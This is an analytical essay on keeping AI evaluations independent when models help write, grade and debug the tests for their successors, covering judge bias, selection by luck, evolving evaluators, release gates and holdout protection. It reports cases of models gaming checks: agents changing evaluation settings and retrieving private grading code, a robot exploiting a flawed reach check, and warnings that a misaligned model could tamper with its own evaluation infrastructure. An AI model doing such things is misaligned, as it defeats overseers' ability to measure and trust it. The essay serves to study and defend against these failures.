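Ding and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the answers in both training and evaluation. Anything the model learned about getting high scores from this judge would therefore count as improvement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the scores from GPT-4o mini kept rising after those from the panel had levelled off. The effect is probably smaller with DeepSeek, which is a better judge, but it would take little work to check by regrading the existing answers with a judge from another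 model family.

Guan and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for evaluation than for training. It gave their 8B model 45.1 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 when a frozen copy of the model wrote the new criteria and 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote them. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to score well with its training grader.

However, a new judge does not help if the new rubric has the same gaps as the old one. HealthBench's criteria come from people, but about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for what they include. The medical model that Mahmoud's team trained with the better judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A higher HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that answers contain more of what physicians asked for, but weaker evidence that the answers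 are better.

This makes the small human comparison by Guan's team valuable. On 50 medical prompts, people preferred the team's model overall on 21 (42%) and the version with a frozen rubric writer on 14 (28%), with the rest tied. A gap that small could easily be luck. The team's model did best on conciseness and relevance and worst on completeness, the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues found. A penalty for long answers in the reward may explain the difference.

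In J-Zero, the researchers used the benchmarks to choose which version of each system to report. They stopped training when the system's average score on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and reported the best version before that. This matters little for J-Zero's own scores, which rose in every round, and the same rule applied to the systems it was compared with. It would matter more for a system whose scores went up and down, because the reported version's high score would be partly due to chance.

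## Choosing a successor with tests its predecessor shaped

Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model as well as to train them. A laboratory tests many versions before it releases one, and an automated loop may propose hundreds of changes to an agent and keep those that raise its score. The current model often helps produce these scores. Its successor can benefit even if it wrote none of the questions, because models from one family tend to make the same mistakes.

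### How a predecessor gets into the evidence

A current model can draft the test questions, decide which to keep, grade the answers and repair the code that runs the tests. Repairs can bias a comparison even when every one is correct, though they seem the most harmless of these tasks.

Suppose an old and a new version each pass 700 of 1,000 tasks. The current model looks through the new version's 300 failures and finds 30 tasks whose tests reject some correct answers, and the developers delete them. The old version had passed 15 of the 30, so its score is now 685 out of 970 (70.6%), while the new version's is 700 out of 970 (72.2%). The new version leads by more than 1.5 points, though it is no better, because nobody looked for faulty tasks among those that only the old version failed. Checking both versions' failures would remove this advantage.

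It would not remove a second one. A model that checks a related model's failures is more likely to judge the test faulty when it would have given the rejected answer itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, that staff had used the model "extensively" to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful goals, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

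Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous goals and had found no evidence of any. It writes that it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. The argument from lack of evidence is partly circular, since some of the evidence presumably came from the infrastructure that the model had debugged, but Anthropic also used pilot deployments, outside testers and studies of the model's internal activity.

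Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its alignment assessment, partly because of its "limited reliability on complex tasks". This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. The report's arguments are also mainly about sabotage. A model with no harmful goals can still misread a task in the same way as its successor, and the report's arguments give no reason to think this is less likely.

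OpenAI similarly used early versions of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and "diagnose test results and evaluations", according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI presents this as a gain in speed. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) rightly cautions that the model did not build itself, and that other software firms now use models for much the same work. This routine work still matters for the independence of the evaluation, because diagnosing a failed test includes deciding whether the model or the test was at fault.

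By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to the company's risk report that month (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the report. With access to internal messages, documents and code, the model spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

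The model pointed out its conflict of interest before calling the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms. It said that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also said that Anthropic had redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

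The review's criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise because, as with the brain-shunt study, a bias towards a favourable result makes an unfavourable one more believable. Publishing the review was a good decision, but it does not replace an outside review. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governance bodies, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

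Outside readers have objected to how much of the grading is done by models from the same family. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, describes most of the card as "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, and complains that outside testers had only days. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues more precisely that evaluators from one family may agree because they share assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, which doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

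Anthropic tested for one form of this bias by asking Claude models to rate transcripts and telling them in some cases that Claude had written the transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the label raised ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and by more for the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about the effect of labels, but the test cannot detect a blind spot that the judge and the candidate share.

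### Changes that win by luck

A successor can also win because its developers tried many versions and kept the one that scored best. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses this for recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes lasting changes to itself that are meant to help it improve further.

They consider a loop that scores an initial system and then N proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current system's score. None of the proposals is any better than the initial system, so the scores differ only by noise. The second system to be scored has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

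1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

The score of the last accepted system is the highest of N + 1 random draws. The last column below assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what a 500-question test gives for a model that answers 70% correctly:

| Proposals, none of them better | Changes accepted, on average | Rise in the development score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points |
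| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points |

An audit on fresh tasks, with a grader that played no part in the selection, would show an average gain of zero, even though a developer who saw six successive improvements and a gain of 6.5 points would probably believe the gain was real. The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scored, so cutting the number of rounds does not help if each round tries more candidates.

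These are benchmark figures, and real loops will differ from them. Candidates that take the same test share some of the same luck, which reduces the false gain. If they shared all of it, the loop would accept nothing. But the pattern does occur. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

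nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raises a related objection to how Anthropic tested Claude 4. The company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots, saved at different points in training, and used the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist suspects an unstated rule of carrying on until enough of the tests pass. Under such a rule, the released version passes by construction.

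Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of all prompts and passes a 100-prompt test if it misbehaves at most twice. It has a 12% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten equally flawed snapshots, each with fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 72%. For dangerous capabilities, by contrast, Anthropic's rule with Opus 4.6 was to take the highest score that any snapshot had achieved, so luck could only make the model look more dangerous than it was.

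Requiring each change to pass a separate confirmation test helps, but small errors can still build up. *Regimes* (2026), a study of a loop with such a test, warns that a series of accepted changes, each within the noise, can leave the final system no better than an earlier one. Chen and colleagues recommend running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, as a control to measure how much gain to expect from luck.

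### Errors that the audit shares

Fresh tasks don't help if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the selection. In the model used by Chen and colleagues, the development judge gives a system its true quality plus a bias b, plus noise. The auditor's score contains a fraction λ of the same bias. If λ is 0, the auditor's errors are unrelated to b, and if λ is 1, the auditor shares the bias in full. On average,

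audited gain = true gain + λ × growth in b

Suppose the old version has a true quality of 60 and its successor 61. The development judge likes long, confident answers, which are worth 2 undeserved points to the old version and 10 to the new one, so the bias grows by 8:

| Grader | λ | Old version | Successor | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development judge | 1 | 62 | 71 | 9 |
| Auditor who shares half the bias | 0.5 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
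| Independent auditor | 0 | 60 | 61 | 1 |

The middle auditor reports five times the true gain. If the successor's true quality were 57, this auditor would still score it 62 and approve a model that is 3 points worse than the one it replaces.

A bias that is the same for both versions cancels out, so only growth in the bias matters. Selection encourages that growth, as training does. Chen and colleagues show that if each accepted change raises the bias, b, by at least δ and none lowers it, the audit overstates the gain by at least λ × δ per accepted change. With λ at 0.5 and δ at 1 point, six generations add at least 3 points to the overstatement.

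An auditor from another family doesn't guarantee a low λ. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, for example, the Gemma judge's growing acceptance of wrong answers implies a λ of about 0.6. To estimate it, the developer needs a trusted measure of the true gain:

λ = (audited gain − true gain) ÷ (development gain − true gain)

In the table, this is (5 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.5. The trusted measure can be a program that checks the relevant property, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled cases. It has to cover outputs produced after the selection, since those exploit the bias. For open-ended tasks, developers often have no such measure, so they cannot tell how much of an audited gain is real.

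Chen and colleagues describe two cases that fit this pattern. In a system called MASS, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, while another generated the synthetic tasks and was one of the two outside judges. The judges' scores rose, but results stayed flat on two benchmarks with executable tests. In the other case, a robot had to reach a target. Its loop accepted only changes that passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The code that checked its reach used a spherical boundary, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the surface. New scenes could not reveal this because the same flawed check scored them.

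### When the judge changes between rounds

A developer who improves the judge along with the model can no longer compare scores from different rounds. Suppose version 1 scored 62 from the old judge and version 2 scores 70 from a new one. If the developer kept version 1's answers, the new judge can regrade them. Say it gives them 68. The apparent gain then splits into two parts:

70 − 62 = (70 − 68) + (68 − 62)

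Only 2 of the 8 points come from better answers, and the other 6 come from a more generous judge.

Regrading puts both versions on one scale, but it doesn't show that the scale is right. The old judge might give version 2 only 61 and so rank version 1 higher, while the new judge ranks version 2 higher. Someone then has to find out which judge is better, and the models' scores alone can't settle that. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a system revises its own criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures.

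People change criteria between generations too. The Next Web reports that one of Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the change, but a model that falls below the new threshold could have crossed the old one. According to the same report, Anthropic also retroactively raised its published assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to low, after finding that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor traffic.

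Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that changes its evaluators under fixed rules. It improves agents and their evaluators side by side, in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so all the grades are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with objective or human labels. For evaluators of Olympiad proofs, the anchor consists of proofs that people have graded.
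3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. The program erases every record that depended on the old evaluator. The new evaluator regrades an old agent's stored outputs when the search returns to that agent.

The program has stored the outputs, so it can regrade them without running the agents again. The amount of regrading also stays manageable if evaluators change less and less often. If the number of evaluations doubles from one change to the next, all the regrading together requires at most twice the original number of evaluations.

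The anchor protects against a worse evaluator only as far as it is accurate. If the measured scores are within 3 points of the evaluators' true scores on the anchor, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse than its predecessor. Erasing the old records matters for the search. When Iacob's team kept them, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a change of evaluator, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new order. Old grades would have continued to determine which agents the search favoured, although this does not show that the new order was better.

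The team also used its changes of evaluator to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer produced by a search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the team's own system, when a reviewer was replaced, the papers it had accepted became a test for its successors, which earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the papers in the human dataset, and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and the successors earned credit for rejecting any paper in the test, even one that deserved acceptance.

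### The evolved prover and its grader

The anchor makes the evaluators comparable, but Chen and colleagues point out that it does not make the outputs being graded comparable. One of Iacob's results shows why this matters.

The system evolved a program for writing mathematical proofs, using a grader that evolved alongside it. In the final comparison, a panel of three graders marked each proof from 0 to 7, and the evolved grader was one of the three. The evolved prover came first with 4.33, ahead of a pipeline that people had designed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 4.07. Iacob and colleagues also report the averages without the evolved grader, from which its own marks can be worked out:

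| Prover | All three graders | Without the evolved grader | Evolved grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 4.9 |
| Human-designed pipeline | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.1 |
| Prover evolved with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 4.0 |

The other two graders rated the evolved prover and the human-designed pipeline almost the same. The whole lead comes from the evolved grader, which scored its own prover 0.9 points higher.

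The evolved grader could still be right. It agreed with human Olympiad grades better than any other grader the team tested, so it may have detected merits that the others missed. But its accuracy on the anchor was measured on ordinary proofs, and may not hold for this prover, which the search had selected for writing proofs that its evolved graders would accept. The lead was also small for the amount of data. The published percentages and errors imply 60 grades per prover, or 20 proofs graded three times each, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4. Human graders could probably settle the question by marking the 40 proofs from the two leading provers.

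The remaining result is still good. The evolved prover matched a pipeline that people had built for this purpose. Without the evolved grader on the panel, it also beat the prover from the fixed-grader search by 0.43 points, but its search budget was much larger. At a similar budget, the provers from both searches scored 3.73 from the full panel.

The team's paper-writing result holds up under the same check. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline writer's. Removing the evolved reviewer from the panel changes these figures to 43.7% and 25.7%, and also removing the baseline search's reviewer changes them to 22.5% and 6.5%. The evolved writer's lead therefore doesn't depend on a reviewer from its own search, although all the reviewers were models and may share a bias toward the same kind of paper.

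In programming, the evolved coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search passed 75.0%. Executable tests decided these results, so a biased grader cannot explain the gap. All the published rates for this benchmark are multiples of 1/112, so the gap is probably 8 attempts out of 112, which is small enough that luck could explain it.

### Gates that a model cannot edit or predict

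Some developers prevent a self-improving system from changing the rule that decides which changes are accepted. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that accepts a change only if it strictly increases externally verified correctness. The system can't edit the gate, and its developers can undo any accepted change in one step. The developers checked that the gate obeys these rules for all 72 combinations of inputs it can receive. On a small model, the loop raised held-out accuracy from 20% to 70%, far more than luck is likely to produce. The rule is less safe for small gains, because a loop that makes no real improvements would also accept any strict gain, including one due to chance.

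*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify the evaluator's tasks and scoring criterion. The ban on reading matters because a system that knows how it is evaluated can exploit the evaluator without modifying it.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this in an extreme case. Suppose a gate is a program that always reaches a verdict, and a candidate counts as good if it outputs 1. Someone can write a candidate that contains the gate's code, runs it to get the verdict on itself, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate has then either accepted a bad candidate or rejected a good one, so no such gate can accept all good candidates and nothing else.

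The theorem still allows a gate that never accepts a bad candidate, if it rejects every doubtful one and so misses some improvements. The theorem also applies only if the candidate can compute the verdict, which is hard when the decision depends on secret tasks or on people. Developers therefore have reason to worry when a predecessor debugs evaluation code. If the code or the tasks later enter the training data, as some of Anthropic's evaluations did, the successor may be able to predict part of its own test.

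### How often researchers run these checks

To find out how well researchers support their claims of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 114 studies in which researchers had built and tested an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursive self-improvement.

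Of these 90, 54 (60%) tested the result on tasks they had not used for any selection. Another 27 reported a weaker separation: 14 also used the test tasks for selection, for example to pick the best checkpoint, 5 held out tasks for only part of the main result, and 8 did not state how the tasks were related to the loop. The remaining 9 reported no test beyond the development tasks. Only 20 studies (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results, so for most systems nobody knows whether a second run would succeed. A control for luck was run in 17 studies (19%).

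In 14 of the 90 studies, the system altered its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference. Independent grading was rarest in studies with open-ended tasks, where it is hardest to replace. Of these 25 studies, 1 relied on human graders alone, 4 on a model judge alone and 15 on a mixture, while 5 had no audit.

Even a sound audit of the final system does not show that it has become better at improving itself, which is the distinctive claim of recursive self-improvement. A later version may gain more only because it starts from a point where gains are easier. Researchers can test the claim by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, but only 4 of the 26 studies that made the claim did so. In one of them, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

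Gains can be real even when the checks on them are poor. In a system called the Mendel Gödel Machine, accuracy on the tasks used for selection rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The resulting agent also gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks, about a quarter to a third of its gain on the selection tasks.

The census itself relied on a model for much of its coding. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed the codes, and a person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing them. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. The assistant had therefore been right on 81% of 900 codes. Its errors changed several results substantially in the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible:

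| Practice | AI assistant's first pass | After human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for selection | 66% | 41% |
| Main result relies at least partly on the development score | 28% | 45% |
| Claims go beyond what the study tested | 17% | 55% |
| Audited repeated runs | 17% | 14% |
| Audited successive rounds | 24% | 45% |
| Ran a control for luck | 7% | 28% |

The assistant judged the independence of the tests and the scope of the claims too generously, but it also missed many audits and controls. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, though no person checked most of the codes outside the sample.

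Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement, human coders found that 45% had selection-independent tests and 14% had audited reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 45% figure runs from about 27% to 65%, which doesn't rule out the census figure. But the direction of the assistant's errors in coding selection-independent tests suggests that 60% is too high.

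## Building and protecting an independent holdout

A holdout is test material that a team keeps away from the models and decisions it wants to assess later. When models write tests, secrecy alone is not enough, because a model can do undeservedly well on a secret test that a relative wrote. The team also has to control who writes the test, when they finish it and what information comes back from it:

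| Step | Entry point it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record who or what produced every item, key, rubric and grade | None by itself, but the other steps need it | Influence that nobody recorded |
| 2. Split by author lineage | Writing items, keys and rubrics, and grading | Errors that families share |
| 3. Freeze the criteria before the candidate exists | Choosing or repairing items to suit a candidate | Errors already in the criteria |
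| 4. Keep items, keys and grading code out of reach | Leaks and tampering | Developers who see the questions during the test |
| 5. Limit how often results come back | Selecting versions by trial and error | Slow wear from the results that do come back |
| 6. Retire and replace items | Leaks and wear that build up over time | New items that are harder or easier than the old ones |

The order matters, because a team that never recorded who wrote its questions can't split them by author.

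### Recording who made what

For every item, the record should name who proposed the topic, who wrote the question and the answer key or rubric, who edited them, and who decided to keep the item. Where a model did any of this, the record should also give the exact version, the prompt and the date. Grades and changes to the grading code need the same entries.

The record should also cover filtering. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wanted to write new questions to match TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. Its makers had discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version was no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could not repeat the filtering and had to restrict their work to the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA.

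The team must also decide which models are related. Models from the same developer clearly are, and so is a model that another company trained on that developer's outputs, though the company may not disclose that it did so. In doubtful cases it is safer to assume a relationship, because the team loses some usable items if the assumption is wrong, but missing a real relationship reintroduces the bias.

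### Why a random split is no holdout here

Take the earlier example in which family A wrote 70% of a test, family B 30% and family C none. If a team shuffles the items and hides half of them, A will have written about 70% of each half. On average, A's model scores 0.77 on the public half and 0.77 on the hidden half, ahead of C's better model with 0.74 on both. The agreement between the halves looks like confirmation, but it only shows that both contain the same bias:

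public score − hidden score = fitting to the public items + noise

When a test written by a model's own family is split at random into a public set and a holdout, the bias from authorship affects the model's scores on both sets and cancels when they are compared. The comparison can therefore show whether the model has adapted to particular public questions, but it can't detect the authorship bias.

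A split by lineage removes the items that a candidate's own model family wrote. Comparing A with C therefore uses only B's items, on which A's model scores 0.70 and C's scores 0.74, the correct order. No items remain for comparing A with B, because their families wrote all of them. This is one reason to include questions written by people. Judge models should likewise not grade models from their own family.

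A drawback of splitting by lineage is that the parts may differ in difficulty or subject. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied Kaggle competitions, where contestants see their scores on a public part of the test and scores on a private part decide the winner. In several competitions with unusually large gaps between public and private scores, the organisers had not split the data at random. In a contest on decoding brain activity, for example, they divided the recordings by person.

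A team should compare different models' scores on the same author's items, rather than one model's scores across authors. It also needs to split the items both by lineage and at random, which it can do by grouping them by lineage and then randomly dividing each group into a development set and a hidden set.

### Where independent criteria can come from

| Source | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
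| Human experts | Hours of skilled work per item | Mistakes, disagreements and undeclared help from models |
| Executable checks | Work to write them, then very little per answer | They cover only what a program can test |
| Real outcomes that arrive later | Waiting, often for months | Luck, and outcomes that the model itself influenced |
| Authors from unrelated families | Little | Mistakes that all families make, and hidden relationships |

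Human experts are the most flexible source, but fewer now work without AI. An expert who corrects a model's draft probably keeps the draft's topic and its standard for a good answer. The *DoGMaTiQ* results suggest that who writes the draft matters more than who edits it, so a team should count an edited draft as the model's work.

Even using a model only to check an expert's key introduces a bias, because the model will mostly flag answers that differ from its own. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, the model won't flag it, and the mistake will stay in the key and raise the model's score. Having models from several families check every item reduces this problem. Haimes and colleagues avoided it by using no language models to create their questions, which they acknowledge took much more time.

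Executable checks are the best choice where they apply, if no model from the candidate's family wrote them. They can still be wrong, as the robot's reach check was.

Later outcomes are attractive as a holdout because nobody can know them when the model answers. A team can ask a model in January which software changes will cause a failure by June, then check the predictions in June. However, if engineers read the predictions and fix the flagged changes, the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms. The predictions must therefore stay sealed until the outcomes are known, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

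Other model families are by far the cheapest source, and using them removes the advantage a candidate model has on tests written by its own family. They can't replace the other three sources, because models from different families make many of the same errors.

### Freezing the criteria

A team should freeze everything that can change a score: the items, keys, rubrics and weights, the judge's version and instructions, the formula that combines the grades, and the rule for dropping a faulty item. The team can then publish a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that would be different if anyone altered them. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the files' content, and outsiders can later check the files against it.

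It is better to write the holdout's criteria before training starts than just before the test, because someone who has read a few of the candidate model's answers may unintentionally write criteria that reward its habits.

Some frozen items will turn out to be wrong, and errors that nobody notices will stay in the holdout. To keep repairs from favoring one candidate, the person who decides on them should review the disputed items for all candidates without knowing which candidate would gain, and the team should report the scores before and after the repairs.

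### Keeping the test out of the candidate's reach

Telling an agent not to look at the test is weak protection if the agent can open the test files. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), Claude-based agents developed machine-learning models in a workspace that did not contain the validation examples used to compare those models. An agent could use those examples only by submitting a model to a separate program, which returned a score or a single bit.

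In another experiment, the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen. Because the instruction encouraged this, the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave by default.

The grading code needs the same protection as the questions. According to OpenAI, agents on its research computers changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026.

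Commercial models create a different problem, because the evaluator has to send each question to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer may log these questions and train on them later. They contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose takers can remember and pass on only a little of it. A contract that forbids logging helps, and running the model on the evaluator's own machines helps more. Without either, the evaluator should treat a question as exposed after its first use.

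### What to publish

Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check a benchmark. Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content, such as questions and keys, from its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They recommend private content and public design, and compare existing tests on both:

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Published, with studies of how well it predicts college grades |
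| NIST's face recognition test | Secret, often even afterwards | Published protocols and detailed results |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret | Mostly undisclosed |
| Stanford's HELM | Public | Public |

Their recommendation seems right for questions and keys. But they also count the formula for combining scores as content, and outsiders need that formula to see whether a family's own items or grades entered its score. One argument for hiding it comes from an economic model, cited by Truong and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the weights makes people spread their effort over several goals instead of exploiting one. A team could keep the weights secret until the test is over and publish them with the results.

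The authorship record should be in the public part from the start. A statement such as "family A wrote 20% of the items and graded none of its own answers" reveals no questions. Without this record, secrecy can hide the conflict of interest that an independent holdout should prevent. Wohnig and colleagues warn that benchmark creators may even collude with model developers, and hiding the questions from the public does not prevent this.

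### How repeated use wears out a holdout

Every score that comes back reveals something about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no skill at the task:

1. Submit many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions.
2. Keep the sets that score better than half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

On a test of 1,000 two-choice questions, a random set of answers gets about 500 right, give or take 16. The sets that score above half are right slightly more often than chance on each question, and a majority vote among them combines these small advantages. The vote scores about 57% with 100 random submissions and about 64% with 400, but its answers are no better than chance on any other test.

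Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. All the labels were coin flips, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout.

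The reusable holdout compares each result on the development data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The holdout can confirm a huge number of sound results, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that it can handle only a limited number of bad ones, and that this limit grows with the square of the holdout's size.

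For model-written tests, the development and hidden items must come from the same mix of authors. Otherwise an ordinary difference between authors will look like overfitting and use up the budget.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. When exact scores are published, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, so the same increase raises it by only about a quarter. On 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as exact scores.

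The protection weakens if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with 50 agents working on the same model should therefore have them all share one Ladder.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, which could have made the scores meaningless. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by testing the models on new photographs collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept almost the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, whereas overfitting should have made later gains shrink. Recht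 and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

Roelofs and colleagues found similarly little overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Even among the best submissions, the effect was usually below 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits.

One explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. The figure would have been 62% if their errors were independent. Testing many similar models is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing many different ones.

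Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are simple to describe. They had a fresh agent rebuild a model from a summary of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments, and the rebuilt model largely matched the original. A summary that short can carry little information about particular validation examples. Agents that received only one bit per submission, telling them whether they had beaten their best score, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Restricting feedback may therefore do very little harm to a team's results.

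The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle shows that people can reuse a test many times without making it invalid, but it offers no reassurance about tests written by models. A model has an advantage on questions written by related models even the first time it takes the test.

### A promotion rule with a guarantee

Even if total overfitting is small, many of the changes a loop accepts may be useless. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule called REUSE, designed to prevent this. The rule compares each proposed version with the current one on a fixed hidden set and tells the proposer only which version it accepted, if any.

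For pass/fail items, REUSE counts the items on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half of these. REUSE accepts the new version only if its share of wins would be very unlikely by chance. The permitted chance of error in round t, after p accepted changes and with K proposals per round, is

α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

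Here α is the permitted chance of any error in the whole run, often 5%, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to distribute p acceptances over the earlier rounds. The decisions are the only information about the hidden set that reaches the proposer, so for any given history of decisions, the proposals don't depend on that set. REUSE divides the permitted error among all these histories, so with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a real improvement.

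The researchers tested the rule on one task, predicting forest types from map data. A small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and 50,000 separate cases showed which accepted changes were real improvements. These are the results of 30 runs with a hidden set of 2,000 cases:

| Rule | Final true gain, in points | Changes accepted per run | False changes in all runs |
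|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best proposal if it scores higher | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 |
| Separate test of each proposal at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Permitted error divided equally among all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The population search accepted 89 false changes, 20.7% of all the changes it accepted. REUSE accepted none, but its final classifier was no better than the simplest rule's. In this experiment, false changes mostly wasted effort and did little lasting harm. Dividing the error equally also prevented every false change, so the results don't show that REUSE's accounting for histories was necessary. REUSE's practical advantage was that it found more of the real improvements.

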